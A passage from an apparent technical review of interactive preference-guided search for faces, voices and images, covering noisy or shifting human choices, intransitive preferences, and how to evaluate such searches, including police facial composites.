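A pairwise search stores no scores, so the person judges the parent again each time they compare it with a new child, and a voice that has won ten rounds can lose the eleventh by accident. The program can compensate by making the parent harder to replace. Requiring every challenger to win twice in a row lowers the floor by 29%, compared with 18% for taking the majority of three answers. The second question is needed only when the challenger wins the first, so near the target a round takes about one and a half questions on average.

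Requiring two wins slows the search. A child exactly as good as its parent now replaces it a quarter of the time instead of half, and many slightly better children also fail. In the first few rounds, when the differences are large and the search has far to go, a single win should be enough for a child to replace its parent. The two-win rule is more useful once the person starts having trouble telling the pairs apart.

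## When preferences shift, conflict or are missing

Asking a question again corrects random errors, but it doesn't help if the person has changed their mind, has no preference, or picked a face only for its hair. The table lists four such problems.

| Problem | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The goal has moved | The person reverses earlier choices, always in the same direction | Give old choices less weight and widen the search |
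| Choices form a cycle | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every time | Show all three together and bring back earlier winners |
| There is no preference | Answers are slow and change when the pair returns | Show candidates that differ more, or accept "neither" |
| The person is choosing strategically | The picks have little in common with one another | Breed from the picks, but ask separately which is closest |

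### A goal that moves during the search

New outputs can change what a person wants. In the SwipeGANSpace study, Nakashima and colleagues asked participants to imagine each avatar before making it. One participant wanted a male avatar, began to lean toward a female one after several female faces appeared, and eventually went back to male faces. Another wrote that a face completely unlike the earlier ones had inspired them to change their preferences. A third was satisfied with an avatar that differed from their first idea. These written comments show that preferences can change, but they don't measure how often or by how much.

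Two parts of the design make it easier for the user to reconsider earlier choices. Each new face has to beat only the previous one, not a long-standing favourite, so an unfamiliar kind of face can win immediately. The bandit algorithm's bonus for components it has tried less often can also bring back a feature that seemed settled.

The rest of a component's score is its win rate over the whole search, which changes slowly. If varying a component failed ten times and then succeeded five times, its win rate would be only 33%. Nakashima and colleagues suggest giving recent results more weight. If each result counted for 80% as much as the one after it, the same record would give a win rate of 70%. The program would then vary that component more often. But it would also have to discount the old comparisons in the component's preference model, which decides what value to try.

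A program that learns nothing can also seem to improve if the user's preferences shift. *DeepDrummer* (2020) describes a drum-loop generator that learns a listener's taste from 80 ratings. Its designers worried that a listener might like 20% of the loops at the start and 35% at the end even if the program had learned nothing, so they added a second phase. In this phase, the listener rates loops from earlier and later versions of the program in shuffled order, without knowing which is which. If the later loops still score higher, the program has improved. If the listener now likes both kinds equally, the earlier rise probably came from a change in the listener's taste.

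A shift in preference can be harmful. Bontrager and colleagues warn that if a crime victim used their system to recreate an attacker's face, the faces on the screen would probably bias the victim's memory. Even a generator that could produce every face perfectly would need extensive testing before it was used this way. A program that adapted quickly to the victim's new preference would only help the victim move away from the right face.

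Carlisi and colleagues found no clear sign that people's goals drift between sessions. When people repeated their searches for emotional expressions, the results after a month did not differ significantly from those after 30 minutes, though random variation could have hidden a small drift. Goals may change more because of what people see during a search than because time passes.

### When to discard old choices

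The usual way to help a fitted model follow a new goal is to discount old choices. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this when training language models on preferences collected over a long period. It lets utility change over time and multiplies each comparison's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step into the past. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes the ordinary model with fixed preferences.

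Suppose someone chooses long hair 20 times and then changes their mind. If all choices count equally, it takes 21 choices of short hair to outweigh them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it takes six. But discounting also discards useful evidence when the person's preference hasn't changed. For a simple average, 50 choices discounted at this rate are about as informative as 19 equally weighted choices, and further choices add almost nothing. People often answer only 10 or 20 questions, so a designer should have some evidence of a shift before discounting this heavily.

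A run of surprising answers is one sign that the user's goal has changed. A well-calibrated model that gives each of three predicted choices a 90% chance will get all three wrong only once in 1,000 times. After such a run, the program can show an early pair again. A reversal on one close pair could be a random error, but reversals on several clear pairs, all toward shorter hair, for example, suggest a new goal. A simpler option is to provide a button for "I've changed my mind".

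Most changes affect only part of what a person wants. Someone who decides against glasses may still want the same age and expression, so discounting all their earlier choices would make them answer settled questions again. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a program that forgets selectively. The program chooses between language-model responses for a user and predicts the user's rating of each one. It also tracks how certain it is about each combination of features. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the program becomes less certain about the features of the response it chose, so it explores those features again. If a user who liked short, formal answers starts to prefer long ones, the program should reconsider length and leave formality alone.

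A test of selective forgetting used data from 1,500 people and 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, models that never updated had an average rating of 0.480 after the change, worse than the 0.537 from picking responses at random. Selective forgetting scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher than uniform discounting and methods that keep only the latest answers. It also scored 0.04 higher than a program that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating, and about the same as that program when preferences didn't change.

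This method would need changes to work in a search by one person. It learned from thousands of ratings by many users, while one person's search may have 20 choices. The latest error also makes up 70% of the running average it uses to detect a change, so one wrong click could look like a new preference. SwipeGANSpace could use a simpler version of the idea, because it has a separate model for each component. If the unexpected choices all involve one component, the program could reset that component's model and keep the others.

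Reducing the weight of old choices is safer than deleting them. The person who went from male avatars to female ones and back would have had to start again if the program had deleted the early answers. Saving a copy of the model and the best candidate each time a person's preferences seem to change would let them return to earlier ones.

An evolutionary search may have no old choices to discard, but it may have become too narrow to follow a new goal. The mutations may have shrunk, as in the emotion search by Zhou and colleagues, or the population may have gathered around the old goal, as in differential evolution. The program should restore the original mutation strength or replace some of the population with random candidates, while keeping the old favourite in case the person wants it back.

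### Three voices in a circle

Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed how a reasonable rule can break this pattern. Suppose a listener scores three voices on how well they match the target's pitch and its rasp, each out of 10.

| Voice | Pitch match | Rasp match |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
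| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 3 |

This listener cares more about pitch than rasp, but ignores pitch differences of 2 points or less and decides by rasp instead. They prefer voice A to B and B to C because of the rasp. But A and C differ by 4 points in pitch, so the listener prefers C to A. Each voice loses to one of the others, so none is the best.

A search that keeps one parent can go backwards as a result. Suppose that it starts with B and meets a fourth voice, D, with a pitch match of 6 and a rasp match of 5:

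| Round | Parent | Challenger | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (6, 6) | A (4, 9) | A | Better rasp |
| 2 | A (4, 9) | C (8, 3) | C | Much better pitch |
| 3 | C (8, 3) | D (6, 5) | D | Better rasp |

The program has recorded three improvements, but D has the same pitch as B and a worse rasp, so the listener would choose B over D if offered both. The one-fifth success rule makes matters worse, because three straight wins count as evidence that the steps are too short. In the version that lengthens the step by 50% after each win, the next step would be 3.4 times as long as the first.

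A fitted model fails differently because no set of utilities can make A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. If the listener compares each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three voices the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every comparison, even though the listener gives the same answers every time. More repetitions would only narrow the uncertainty around those equal estimates.

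*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes round in a circle. Let ν(A,B) be the margin by which the person prefers A to B, negative if they prefer B. If utilities explain all the choices, then

ν(A,B) + ν(B,C) + ν(C,A) = 0,

because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the margins are 2, 1 and −1. They add up to 2, so the circular part is ⅔ for each pair, and the rest can be explained by a ranking. The person still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so preferences can have a circular part without forming an actual cycle. The program can measure the circular part, but this doesn't tell it which voice to keep.

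Random answers also produce cycles. Someone who guesses on all three pairs will form a cycle a quarter of the time. If the search shows each pair three times, the chance that a guesser repeats every answer and forms a cycle is only 0.4%, but those nine questions could take up half of a typical search.

Tversky used many more repetitions. He first screened 18 students for signs of cycles and invited the eight who showed them to five weekly sessions. They chose between gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize, and saw each pair 20 times in all. Six of the eight produced cycles, five of them at a statistically significant level. In a second experiment, 15 preselected students chose between college applicants, and 31% of the sets of three applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected from transitive preferences with random errors. None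 of the 15 had noticed any cycles in their choices, and a few firmly denied making them. Tversky designed the options to produce cycles and selected people likely to show them, so these figures don't indicate how common cycles are in general.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and found no clear evidence of intransitive preferences. *Risky decision making* reports that later attempts to replicate Tversky's result failed, and that a person who switches between several transitive preferences could have produced his original data.

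In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to look for cycles that random error can't explain. People take longer and make more errors when two options are nearly equal, so a cycle caused by error should usually include a slow choice. In two sets of experiments on gambles, 54% and 90% of the apparent cycles contained only fast choices. Using a stricter test that allowed for any kind of random error, they also found that a substantial share of the cycles were genuine. A search program can record response times without extra effort from the user, but it would rarely have enough repeated choices for the stricter test.

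The most common cycles in those experiments arose when people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the total change when they saw it. Searches based on mutation may have the same problem because they offer people one small change after another. Every few rounds, the program could ask the person to compare the current candidate with a winner from much earlier. In the example, bringing back B after round 3 would take one extra question and undo the loss.

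Showing A, B and C together also prevents a cycle, because the person has to pick one. Ou and colleagues note that several optimisers have moved from pairs to larger sets partly for this reason. The choice may still depend on which feature the person notices first, but the search can continue from a voice they chose after hearing all three.

Tversky also worked out when cycles can arise if people compare two options feature by feature, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more features, this method is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Cycles can therefore arise when people ignore small differences or give large ones extra weight. Tversky thought that people were more likely to compare in this way when a display presents the options one feature at a time, and to judge each option as a whole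 when the options appear one after another. If he was right, voices played in turn may produce fewer cycles than faces shown side by side, where people can easily compare nose with nose.

### No preference, or no clear target

Models of choice usually assume *completeness*, meaning that a person always prefers one of two options or knows that they are equally good. Often neither is true. People may find both outputs wrong in ways they can't compare, or they may not know what they are looking for. The program can learn from an "I don't know" answer that the person couldn't choose, but not why.

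To find out whether a person has no clear target or the earlier pair was too similar, the program can show them two very different candidates. If they choose quickly and give the same answer later, they do have a preference and the earlier pair was too similar. If their answers keep changing, they probably have no clear target. Favouring whichever output is on the left is another sign of this.

When both outputs are wrong, a forced choice can steer the search in a direction the person doesn't want. One SwipeGANSpace user complained of this and asked for a way to reject both. A participant in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), where experts choose between designs suggested by an optimiser, made the same request. The researchers had left the option out because rejections could bias the search and make it overlook the best design. But their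 program learned only from the designs people chose to test, so it kept suggesting designs those people had already passed over.

"Neither" is awkward for a preference model because choices between two faces depend only on the difference in their utilities, and "neither" means that both utilities are too low. One solution is to treat it as choosing an invisible third option with a fixed utility, such as 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula for larger sets, a user shown two faces with utilities of −2 would then answer "neither" 79% of the time. The answer lowers the utility estimates for both faces and for similar ones. The program should give these answers limited influence early on, so that it doesn't rule out a good face that resembles a bad one. A breeding program can just keep its previous parent and draw a new pair.

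Someone without a clear target first needs to see very different candidates, which can help them discover what they like. The program can wait to narrow the search until their choices become consistent. Describing the target first may also help. Before each SwipeGANSpace search, people wrote down what they had in mind. More than 92% wanted a woman for the receptionist and the childcare worker, while their ideas of a teacher ranged from people in their 20s to people in their 60s. They chose faster for the childcare worker than for the teacher, and Nakashima and colleagues suggest that a strong stereotype makes comparisons easier. But variation across the group doesn't show that any one person was unsure, and people were more satisfied with their results for the teacher than for the sports instructor.

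Carlisi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell from the finished faces whether people had a clear target in mind. Of the 105 fearful faces people bred in their first search, 53 were closer to the average sad face than to the average fearful one. When 108 other people named the emotion in a sample of the faces, they were right for 92% of happy faces but only 31% of fearful ones. The people who bred the faces may have had no clear picture of fear, or a clear picture that looks much like sadness.

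The repeated searches don't settle this. The distance between the face a person produced and the average was about as repeatable for fear as for happiness, which suggests that people had a stable idea of both. Carlisi and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the confusion to the people naming the emotions. But when they compared the faces themselves, the link between faces by the same person was only a third as strong for fear as for happiness. Six screens may have been too few to produce a fearful face.

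### Picking a face for its hair

People with a clear and steady goal may still choose an output that is far from it, because they are thinking about what the program will do next. Bontrager and colleagues found this in their 2018 study of Deep Interactive Evolution. The 16 volunteers first practised by breeding a chair. Each then tried to recreate a shoe, picked from a list of generated images, and a face, taken from their own photo or any public-domain picture. Afterwards, they described their strategies.

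Volunteers rated the shoes they produced at 3.8 out of 5 and the faces at 2.2. This doesn't show that faces are harder to search for, because the target shoe came from the generator itself, so some list of settings was certain to reproduce it. The target face was a photograph, which the generator may have been unable to match. Some volunteers enjoyed the unpredictability, while the lack of control frustrated others.

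Bontrager and colleagues had not expected the volunteers to develop different strategies, but three emerged:

- Over half collected separate traits. They might select one face for its hair and another for its profile, and keep both until a child combined them.
- A quarter selected the closest overall likeness. Half of this group picked only one image per generation and relied on the mutation slider.
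- Two people worked on one trait at a time. They bred many variations of a face with the right hair, for example, until one also had the right jaw.

The study didn't test which strategy works best, but the most popular one violates the assumption that people choose whichever candidate is closer to the target. Suppose hair and jaw each depend on one setting, and the target is at 0.9 for hair and 0.2 for jaw.

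| Face | Hair | Jaw | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Someone collecting traits selects P over Q for its hair and R over Q for its jaw, although Q is the closest to the target overall. A model like the one in PrefGen would conclude that the target is closer to P than to Q and closer to R than to Q. But Q is exactly halfway between P and R, so no point in the space meets both conditions. The model has to treat at least one selection as a mistake, even though the person would make the same selections if asked again.

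Uniform crossover can use these selections because it takes each setting from one parent or the other. A child of P and R is equally likely to be at (0.9, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2), (0.1, 0.8) or (0.1, 0.2), so on average one child in four matches the target. Averaging the parents would work poorly here because the midpoint of P and R is Q, the face the person ignored.

Real traits are harder to combine. If the hair and the jaw each depended on three latent variables, only one child in 64 would inherit all six from the right parents. A screen of 16 children would have about a 22% chance of including at least one, before any mutation. Traits also share variables, though Bontrager and colleagues found that features of two images do combine to some extent. Working on one trait at a time avoids part of this problem, because once all the selected faces have the same hair settings, crossover can't change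 them. However, a fitted model would treat this strategy as a goal that moves from hair to jaw.

The solution is to ask the person two questions. They first select every image with something worth keeping, and these become the parents for crossover. They then mark the image that is closest overall, and the utility model learns only from that answer. The face tool described by Murray and colleagues already collects both answers.

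### Answers meant to steer the program

People can also give answers they know are false because they expect a better result. Someone who disliked a fantasy film might still click "like" to get recommendations for other fantasy films. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*. They showed 21 people a curve while a Bayesian optimiser searched for its highest point. In each round, the optimiser picked a position and requested the curve's height there. Participants could see the whole curve and the optimiser's current estimate, and could report any height they liked.

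An honest answer near a small peak could keep the optimiser searching around it. A participant who reported a false height could make the optimiser look elsewhere, toward the highest peak. Distortion averaged about 20 on a scale from 0 (an honest answer) to 100 (the largest possible distortion). Participants scored significantly higher than the same optimiser with honest answers, and their scores rose faster. Moderate distortion seemed to work best. Participants who said they understood this kind of optimiser did not score significantly higher overall, but there was some evidence that they needed fewer rounds.

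The participants had a large advantage because they could see the highest point and the optimiser couldn't. They also gave numbers, which allow finer control than a choice between two voices. The experiment therefore shows that false answers can help a search when the person knows the goal and can see how the program is responding. In a small pilot that didn't display past answers or the optimiser's estimate, people steered much worse.

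A voice or face search usually doesn't show users its estimate of what they want, so those who try to steer it have to guess how it will react. Someone who picks a voice that is too deep, hoping to push the search toward deeper voices, may find that the program breeds from that voice and keeps producing voices that are too deep. Direct controls, such as a "deeper" button or a way to lock the hair, would make such guesses unnecessary, and users could then go back to choosing the options they prefer.

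## Testing whether the search reached its target

Mertes and colleagues recruited 65 people online and gave each one a personality to put into a voice using VoiceX. Participants then rated how well this had worked, averaging 4.57 out of 5, with no rating below 3. But when they filled in a personality questionnaire about the voices they had made, most of the scores showed little sign of the intended personality.

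### Satisfied users and the wrong personality

The tasks covered the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, some participants tried to make a voice that showed a lot of it, and others tried to make one that showed little. They then scored the voice they had made from 1 to 5 on questionnaire items about that trait.

| Trait | Voices meant to have more | Voices meant to have less | Difference |
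|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.77 | 3.25 | +0.52 |
| Agreeableness | 3.60 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.38 | 3.28 | +0.10 |
| Neuroticism | 2.65 | 2.55 | +0.10 |
| Openness | 3.52 | 3.82 | −0.30 |

Mertes and colleagues see a clear difference in the right direction only for extraversion. But with 65 people split across ten tasks, each task had only six or seven people. Given how much the scores varied, a study of this size was likely to detect only true differences of about 0.8 points or more, so the three small differences don't prove that those voices lacked the intended trait. The extraversion result is not very secure either. If the groups were equal in size, it is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, only slightly more than the 2.3 for openness, where the difference goes in the wrong direction.

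Mertes and colleagues offer two explanations. The questionnaire is designed for people describing themselves, so it may work poorly for voices. Participants may also not have known what a conscientious voice sounds like, since earlier research had found a reliable link between speech and personality only for extraversion. In that case, they may have explored until they found a voice they liked, while thinking they were doing the task.

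They also argue that the mismatch matters less than it seems, because a person's own impression is the most important measure of a voice made for that person. This is reasonable for someone choosing the voice of their own screen reader, but less so for a game designer whose timid character has to sound timid to the players. Even for a personal voice, a rating of 4.57 doesn't show that the search made people satisfied. They might have been just as happy with a random voice from the same synthesiser, which the study didn't offer them.

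### What a fair test needs

A search can fail because the generator can't make the target or because the person can't find it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let r(ideal) be the value to the person of the best output imaginable, r(model) the value of the best output the generator can make, and r(found) the value of the output they end up with. Then

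r(ideal) − r(found) = [r(ideal) − r(model)] + [r(model) − r(found)].

The *producibility gap* is the difference in score between a perfect likeness and the generator's best possible output. The *steerability gap* is the difference between that best output and the one the search found. If a perfect likeness scores 10, the generator's best possible output scores 8 and the search ends at 5, the generator accounts for 2 of the missing points and the search for 3. Both gaps matter, because a generator with only one possible output would have no steerability gap but would be nearly useless.

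The coordinate-descent study of lost voices came close to measuring both the loss from steering and the loss from the reduced space. On its 100-point similarity scale, steering lowered the score by 8 points and the reduced space lowered it by up to 19.

Vafa and colleagues sample an output from the generator, show it to someone, and ask them to reproduce it, so the target is known to be one the generator can produce. Without this step, a poor result could mean either that the search failed or that the generator cannot produce the target. The low ratings for faces in the Deep Interactive Evolution study are hard to interpret for this reason.

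People who didn't do the search should judge whether it reached its target. Evidence for this comes from facial composites, the likenesses that police make with a witness's help. In *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019) had people build a face from memory and rate its likeness to the target. The makers' average rating was 6.97 out of 10, while three judges who knew the targets gave the same faces an average of 4.55. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.19. This may be partly because there were few judges and they also rated from memory.

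In that experiment, makers and judges both gave higher average ratings to the newer of the two composite systems. Self-ratings may therefore help to compare two systems, even though they are a poor guide to which individual faces are good.

A test also needs a control in which the program runs as usual but random choices replace the person's. If the outputs still improve, the program caused the improvement, not the person's choices. The face-sculpting study used such a control.

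Random choices don't reveal whether breeding is any better than looking at a lot of outputs and keeping the best. Suppose a person sees n unrelated outputs of the same general quality and correctly picks the closest to the target. The chance that it beats the first one is

1 − 1/n,

which is 80% for five outputs and 95% for twenty. Someone who listened to 20 random voices would nearly always finish with a better one than they started with. The fair comparison for a 20-voice search is therefore the favourite from 20 random voices. A rival method such as prompting should likewise get the same number of attempts, and its users should be able to submit their best attempt instead of their last.

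The number of judges matters because asking one judge about the same pair ten times doesn't give ten independent comparisons. If judges prefer the search's results 75% of the time, about 29 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing their preference from random choice. If they prefer the results 60% of the time, it takes about 194.

### Prompting toward a picture the model can make

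Vafa and colleagues first applied their test to written prompts. They used ten image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Flux, and created each goal image by giving one of them a random caption from a large collection. A participant saw the image and had five attempts to reproduce it with the same generator, looking at each result before writing the next prompt. The 277 participants made 2,770 attempts at 554 goal images.

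Other people judged the results and called 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They were "very satisfied" with 10%. When they compared each person's fifth image with the first, they found the fifth closer to the goal 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

Judges thought 54% of first prompts described the goal image better than the generated image. In those cases the person had found suitable words, but the generator hadn't produced a matching image. Letting people choose the random seed as well as the words made no significant difference.

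Vafa and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from having more attempts. They gave the first prompt from each of 100 sessions to a language model, which wrote more detailed variations without seeing the goal image or any of the results. They scored the pictures with DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, and compared the best picture from these blind rewrites with the person's own best. The best of four blind rewrites, the same number that people had, achieved 52% of the human improvement, and the best of 20 achieved 87%.

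People were therefore learning something from the pictures, but a program that had no information about the goal made about half as much progress. The program's progress wasn't all luck, because the language model was told to add detail, which could bring a picture closer to a detailed goal even when some of the details were wrong.

The same test on language models gave a similar result. People tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline into a target version, without using any words that appeared only in the target. Their last attempt was better than their first 47% of the time.

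All ten image generators date from 2024 or earlier, so people may reach more of their goals by prompting a current one. The same test can be used with any generator, and it works equally well for a program that users steer by making choices.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues then tested such a program with 500 new participants. Each person saw a goal image and wrote one prompt. In each of the next four rounds, the program offered two variations of the current picture, and the person chose one of them or kept the current picture. This is close to the VoiceX loop, but with two children per round instead of one. A comparison group used its four remaining attempts to rewrite the prompt.

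The program makes a variation by mixing the picture's starting noise z with new random noise ε:

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²).

The step size s lies between 0 and 1. The division keeps the mixture within the noise distribution the generator was trained on. With s = 0.2, the new list is 0.97 times the old noise plus 0.24 times the new noise, so the picture changes little. With s = 0.5, both multipliers are 0.71. With s = 1, none of the old noise remains, and the two pictures share only the prompt.

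The program learned by reinforcement learning to choose the step size for each round from ten sizes between 0.1 and 1. It trained on 60,000 simulated sessions, in which a simulated user always moved to the picture that DreamSim rated closest to the goal. The reward was the improvement from the first picture to the last. For each round, the program kept a running average of the reward for each size and used Thompson sampling to pick which size to try next.

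The program had access to the goal images only during practice. With real users, it followed the learned schedule, and its only information about the goal came from their choices. The paper's main text describes a schedule that also responds to whether the user has just accepted or rejected a suggestion, but its appendix describes only one choice of size per round.

Participants worked on either ordinary pictures or geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity.

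| Method | Pictures: last beats first | Pictures: average gain | Tiles: last beats first | Tiles: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, without learned step sizes | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, with learned step sizes | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

Choosing with learned step sizes produced more than twice the average gain of prompting. Its success rate was also higher than prompting's, by about three standard errors for ordinary pictures and two and a half for tiles. It is less certain how much the learned step sizes contributed. They raised the success rate by 12 percentage points for ordinary pictures (standard error about 7) and by 4 for tiles (standard error about 4).

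The study has no random-choice control, but we can use the mixing formula to work out what one would show. The mixture has the same distribution as the original noise, so the last picture in a random sequence is no more likely to be close to the target than the first. Someone choosing blindly would therefore finish with a closer picture at most half the time, so the rates of 62% to 74% must come from people's choices.

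The comparison with prompting gave the choosers two advantages. Both groups had five attempts, but the choosers saw up to nine pictures and the prompters only five. Choosers could also keep a good picture, while the study scored prompters on their last picture even if an earlier one was better. The choosers' lead could shrink if prompters wrote nine prompts and submitted their favourite picture.

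The experiment doesn't show whether gradual variation helped real people, because no participants tried choosing from nine unrelated pictures. If a person could always pick the closest of nine such pictures made from the same prompt, their choice would beat the first picture 89% of the time, compared with the 74% that real users achieved. For the simulated user, the learned schedule should be at least as good as this method, because completely new noise was one of the options during practice.

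DreamSim both guided the simulated user and scored the final results, so the step sizes may suit DreamSim's measure of similarity better than a person's judgment. Outside judges, like those in the prompting study, would have shown whether they do.

Vafa and colleagues also tested only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already old, because they needed access to its noise and had limited computing power. In their earlier study of newer generators, the average DreamSim score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 over five prompts, about as much as it rose when people chose between pictures from the old one. Choosing may have less of an advantage over prompting when the generator follows prompts well. On the other hand, five attempts is a short search, and two pictures at a time give people little to choose from.

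### Personal settings against an average

When the target is a person's own idea of an emotion, only that person can judge whether the search reached it. They can do this blind, without being told which output is theirs. A blind judgment is a stricter test of satisfaction than the VoiceX rating, because pride in the result can't affect the answer unless the person recognises their output.

Zhou and colleagues used a blind test of this kind. Thirty Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese participants first searched for the arousal and valence settings that best expressed each of seven emotions to them. Fifteen of them later compared speech made with their own settings against speech made with average settings from American recordings, and they preferred their own 76% of the time.

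This shows that the search found better settings than the American averages, but those averages may be easy to beat. They came from an automatic emotion recogniser, not from listeners, and the experiment included no Americans. Listeners from any country might have preferred other settings to those averages.

A second test suggests that much of the benefit didn't come from personalization. Zhou and colleagues averaged the settings found by each cultural group and played the results to 15 new listeners who hadn't done any searching. These listeners preferred the group averages to the American ones 64.8% of the time for Chinese settings, 69.8% for Indonesian and 65.6% for Japanese. The mean is about 67%, so the lead over chance was roughly two-thirds as large with other people's averaged settings as with personal ones. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different listeners.

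Culture seems to account for some of it. When participants ranked speech made with all three groups' settings, they chose their own group's 65% to 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had no preference.

Listeners still need to compare their own settings with the average for their culture. If they can't tell the difference, a designer could offer three cultural presets and skip the search. Listeners could also compare their settings with those of another person from the same culture. Maerten and colleagues made a similar comparison when they showed people images tailored to someone else.

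### Breeding a face from a witness's memory

Police composites are the hardest practical test of choice-guided search. The target is a real face that the witness usually saw only once, and people who know that face must be able to recognize it from the composite.

Older systems ask the witness to describe the face and then choose its eyes, nose and mouth from a library. This relies on recall, which is difficult. Two systems used by police, EFIT-V and EvoFIT, therefore let the witness evolve a face by choosing between whole faces, which relies on recognition.

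As Pike and colleagues describe it, EFIT-V searches the principal components of a database of faces. The operator uses the witness's description only to select a database by sex and ethnicity. The first screen shows nine random faces, and the witness picks the one most like the person they saw. The program then fills the next screen with variations of that face. It reduces the variation with each screen, so the faces look much alike by the tenth. In Pike and colleagues' experiment, the process took an average of 18 minutes, compared with 30 for E-FIT, a feature-based system.

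EvoFIT shows a witness 18 greyscale faces at a time and breeds new ones from several that the witness selects. *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?* (Bayless, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical session, which has only two full rounds of selection and breeding. These produce a rough likeness, which the witness then refines by adjusting properties of the whole face with slider-like controls and adding hair.

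The database limits which faces a witness can reach. Nieves Delgado (2022), in *Race and statistics in facial recognition*, argues that principal component analysis treats the average of a database as the normal face and arranges other faces by how far they differ from it. When researchers sort the databases by race, their ideas about what a typical member of each group looks like become part of the system.

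Vafa and colleagues kept the goal image on the screen, so their test didn't depend on memory. A witness has to work from memory, and even a perfect search can only reach the face as the witness remembers it, without any details the witness never took in. Bayless and colleagues had 32 people watch a video of a face and make a composite the next day. Those who had drunk alcohol before watching made composites that other people rated as poorer likenesses.

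### How often other people can name the face

A composite is useful if someone who knows the person recognises it. *A decade of evolving composite techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) describes a laboratory test based on this. In the standard version, a participant sees an unfamiliar face and, at least a day later, builds a composite with a trained operator who hasn't seen the target. The delay is included because police witnesses usually wait that long. Other people, who know the targets, then try to name the composites without a list of options. Some experiments add composites of people they don't know, so that nobody can work out the last few names by elimination. Finally, these people see photographs of the targets, and the researchers drop their answers for any target they don't know.

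Frowd and colleagues combined 23 studies containing 6,464 naming responses. The table gives the range of results for composites made with a standard interview a day or two after seeing the face.

| Method | Sets of composites | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| EvoFIT, with the hair and outline blurred | 9 | 18–27% |
| EvoFIT, with the hair added at the end | 5 | 37–46% |
| Choosing individual features | 8 | 0–11% |
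| Artist's sketch | 3 | 7–16% |

Most of these comparisons are between separate studies with different targets. Only one study tested EvoFIT directly against a feature system, and people correctly named 22% of the EvoFIT faces and 4% of the feature-system faces. Several of the researchers had helped to develop EvoFIT, so independent replications would be valuable. *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* (Stephan, Caple and colleagues, 2018), a review from outside that group, gives a range of 12% to 55% for composites made by choosing whole faces.

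Breeding explains only part of the improvement. Frowd, Skelton and colleagues recall in *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (2025) that people could name only about 5% of early EvoFIT faces, little better than with the older systems. The rate rose to about 25% after the developers blurred the hair and ears and added controls for properties such as weight and health. It reached 45% when they left the hair out until the end and shortened the interview. Witnesses tend to notice a stranger's hair, but people recognise someone they know mainly by the eyes, nose and mouth. The developers made the search work by directing witnesses' attention to the features that other people would use to recognise the face.

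Interviews can have a similar effect. In one version, the witness spends a minute thinking about the person's character and then judges the whole face on qualities such as honesty. In one study, when hair was added at the end, this interview raised correct naming from 37% to 54%.

EFIT-V has had much less testing of this kind. The 2015 analysis found only one suitable study, in which people named 20.3% of the faces correctly. Participants in that study made the faces soon after seeing the target, when feature systems also do fairly well, so the result doesn't show that EFIT-V would match EvoFIT after two days. Pike and colleagues' judges rated EFIT-V faces higher than E-FIT faces, with averages of 5.01 and 4.11, but ratings are only a substitute for testing whether people recognize the target.

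A naming test also measures how often people give the wrong name, which a likeness rating can't. In the five sets of EvoFIT faces with hair added at the end, people gave a wrong name between 13% and 38% of the time. In the worst set, wrong names were as common as correct ones.

### From the laboratory to police work

Field results are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the people who saw a composite could have recognised the offender. Police also look for other evidence, so a composite may get credit for a case they would have solved without it.

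In EvoFIT's first criminal case, in 2007, two visitors to the park where an assault had happened named a suspect from the composite. Police then found property stolen from the victim at the suspect's home. This was evidence independent of the composite that the name was right.

Frowd and colleagues (2025) report that 20% of composites in a six-month trial by Lancashire police led directly to a suspect. A 12-month trial in Derbyshire produced arrests in 19.3% of cases. Frowd and Hancock (2010) report an arrest rate of 23.4% across three police audits and compare it with 24.5% correct naming in the laboratory. The two figures are encouragingly close, but they measure different things. An arrest requires someone who knows the offender to see the picture and call the police, and the person arrested may be innocent.

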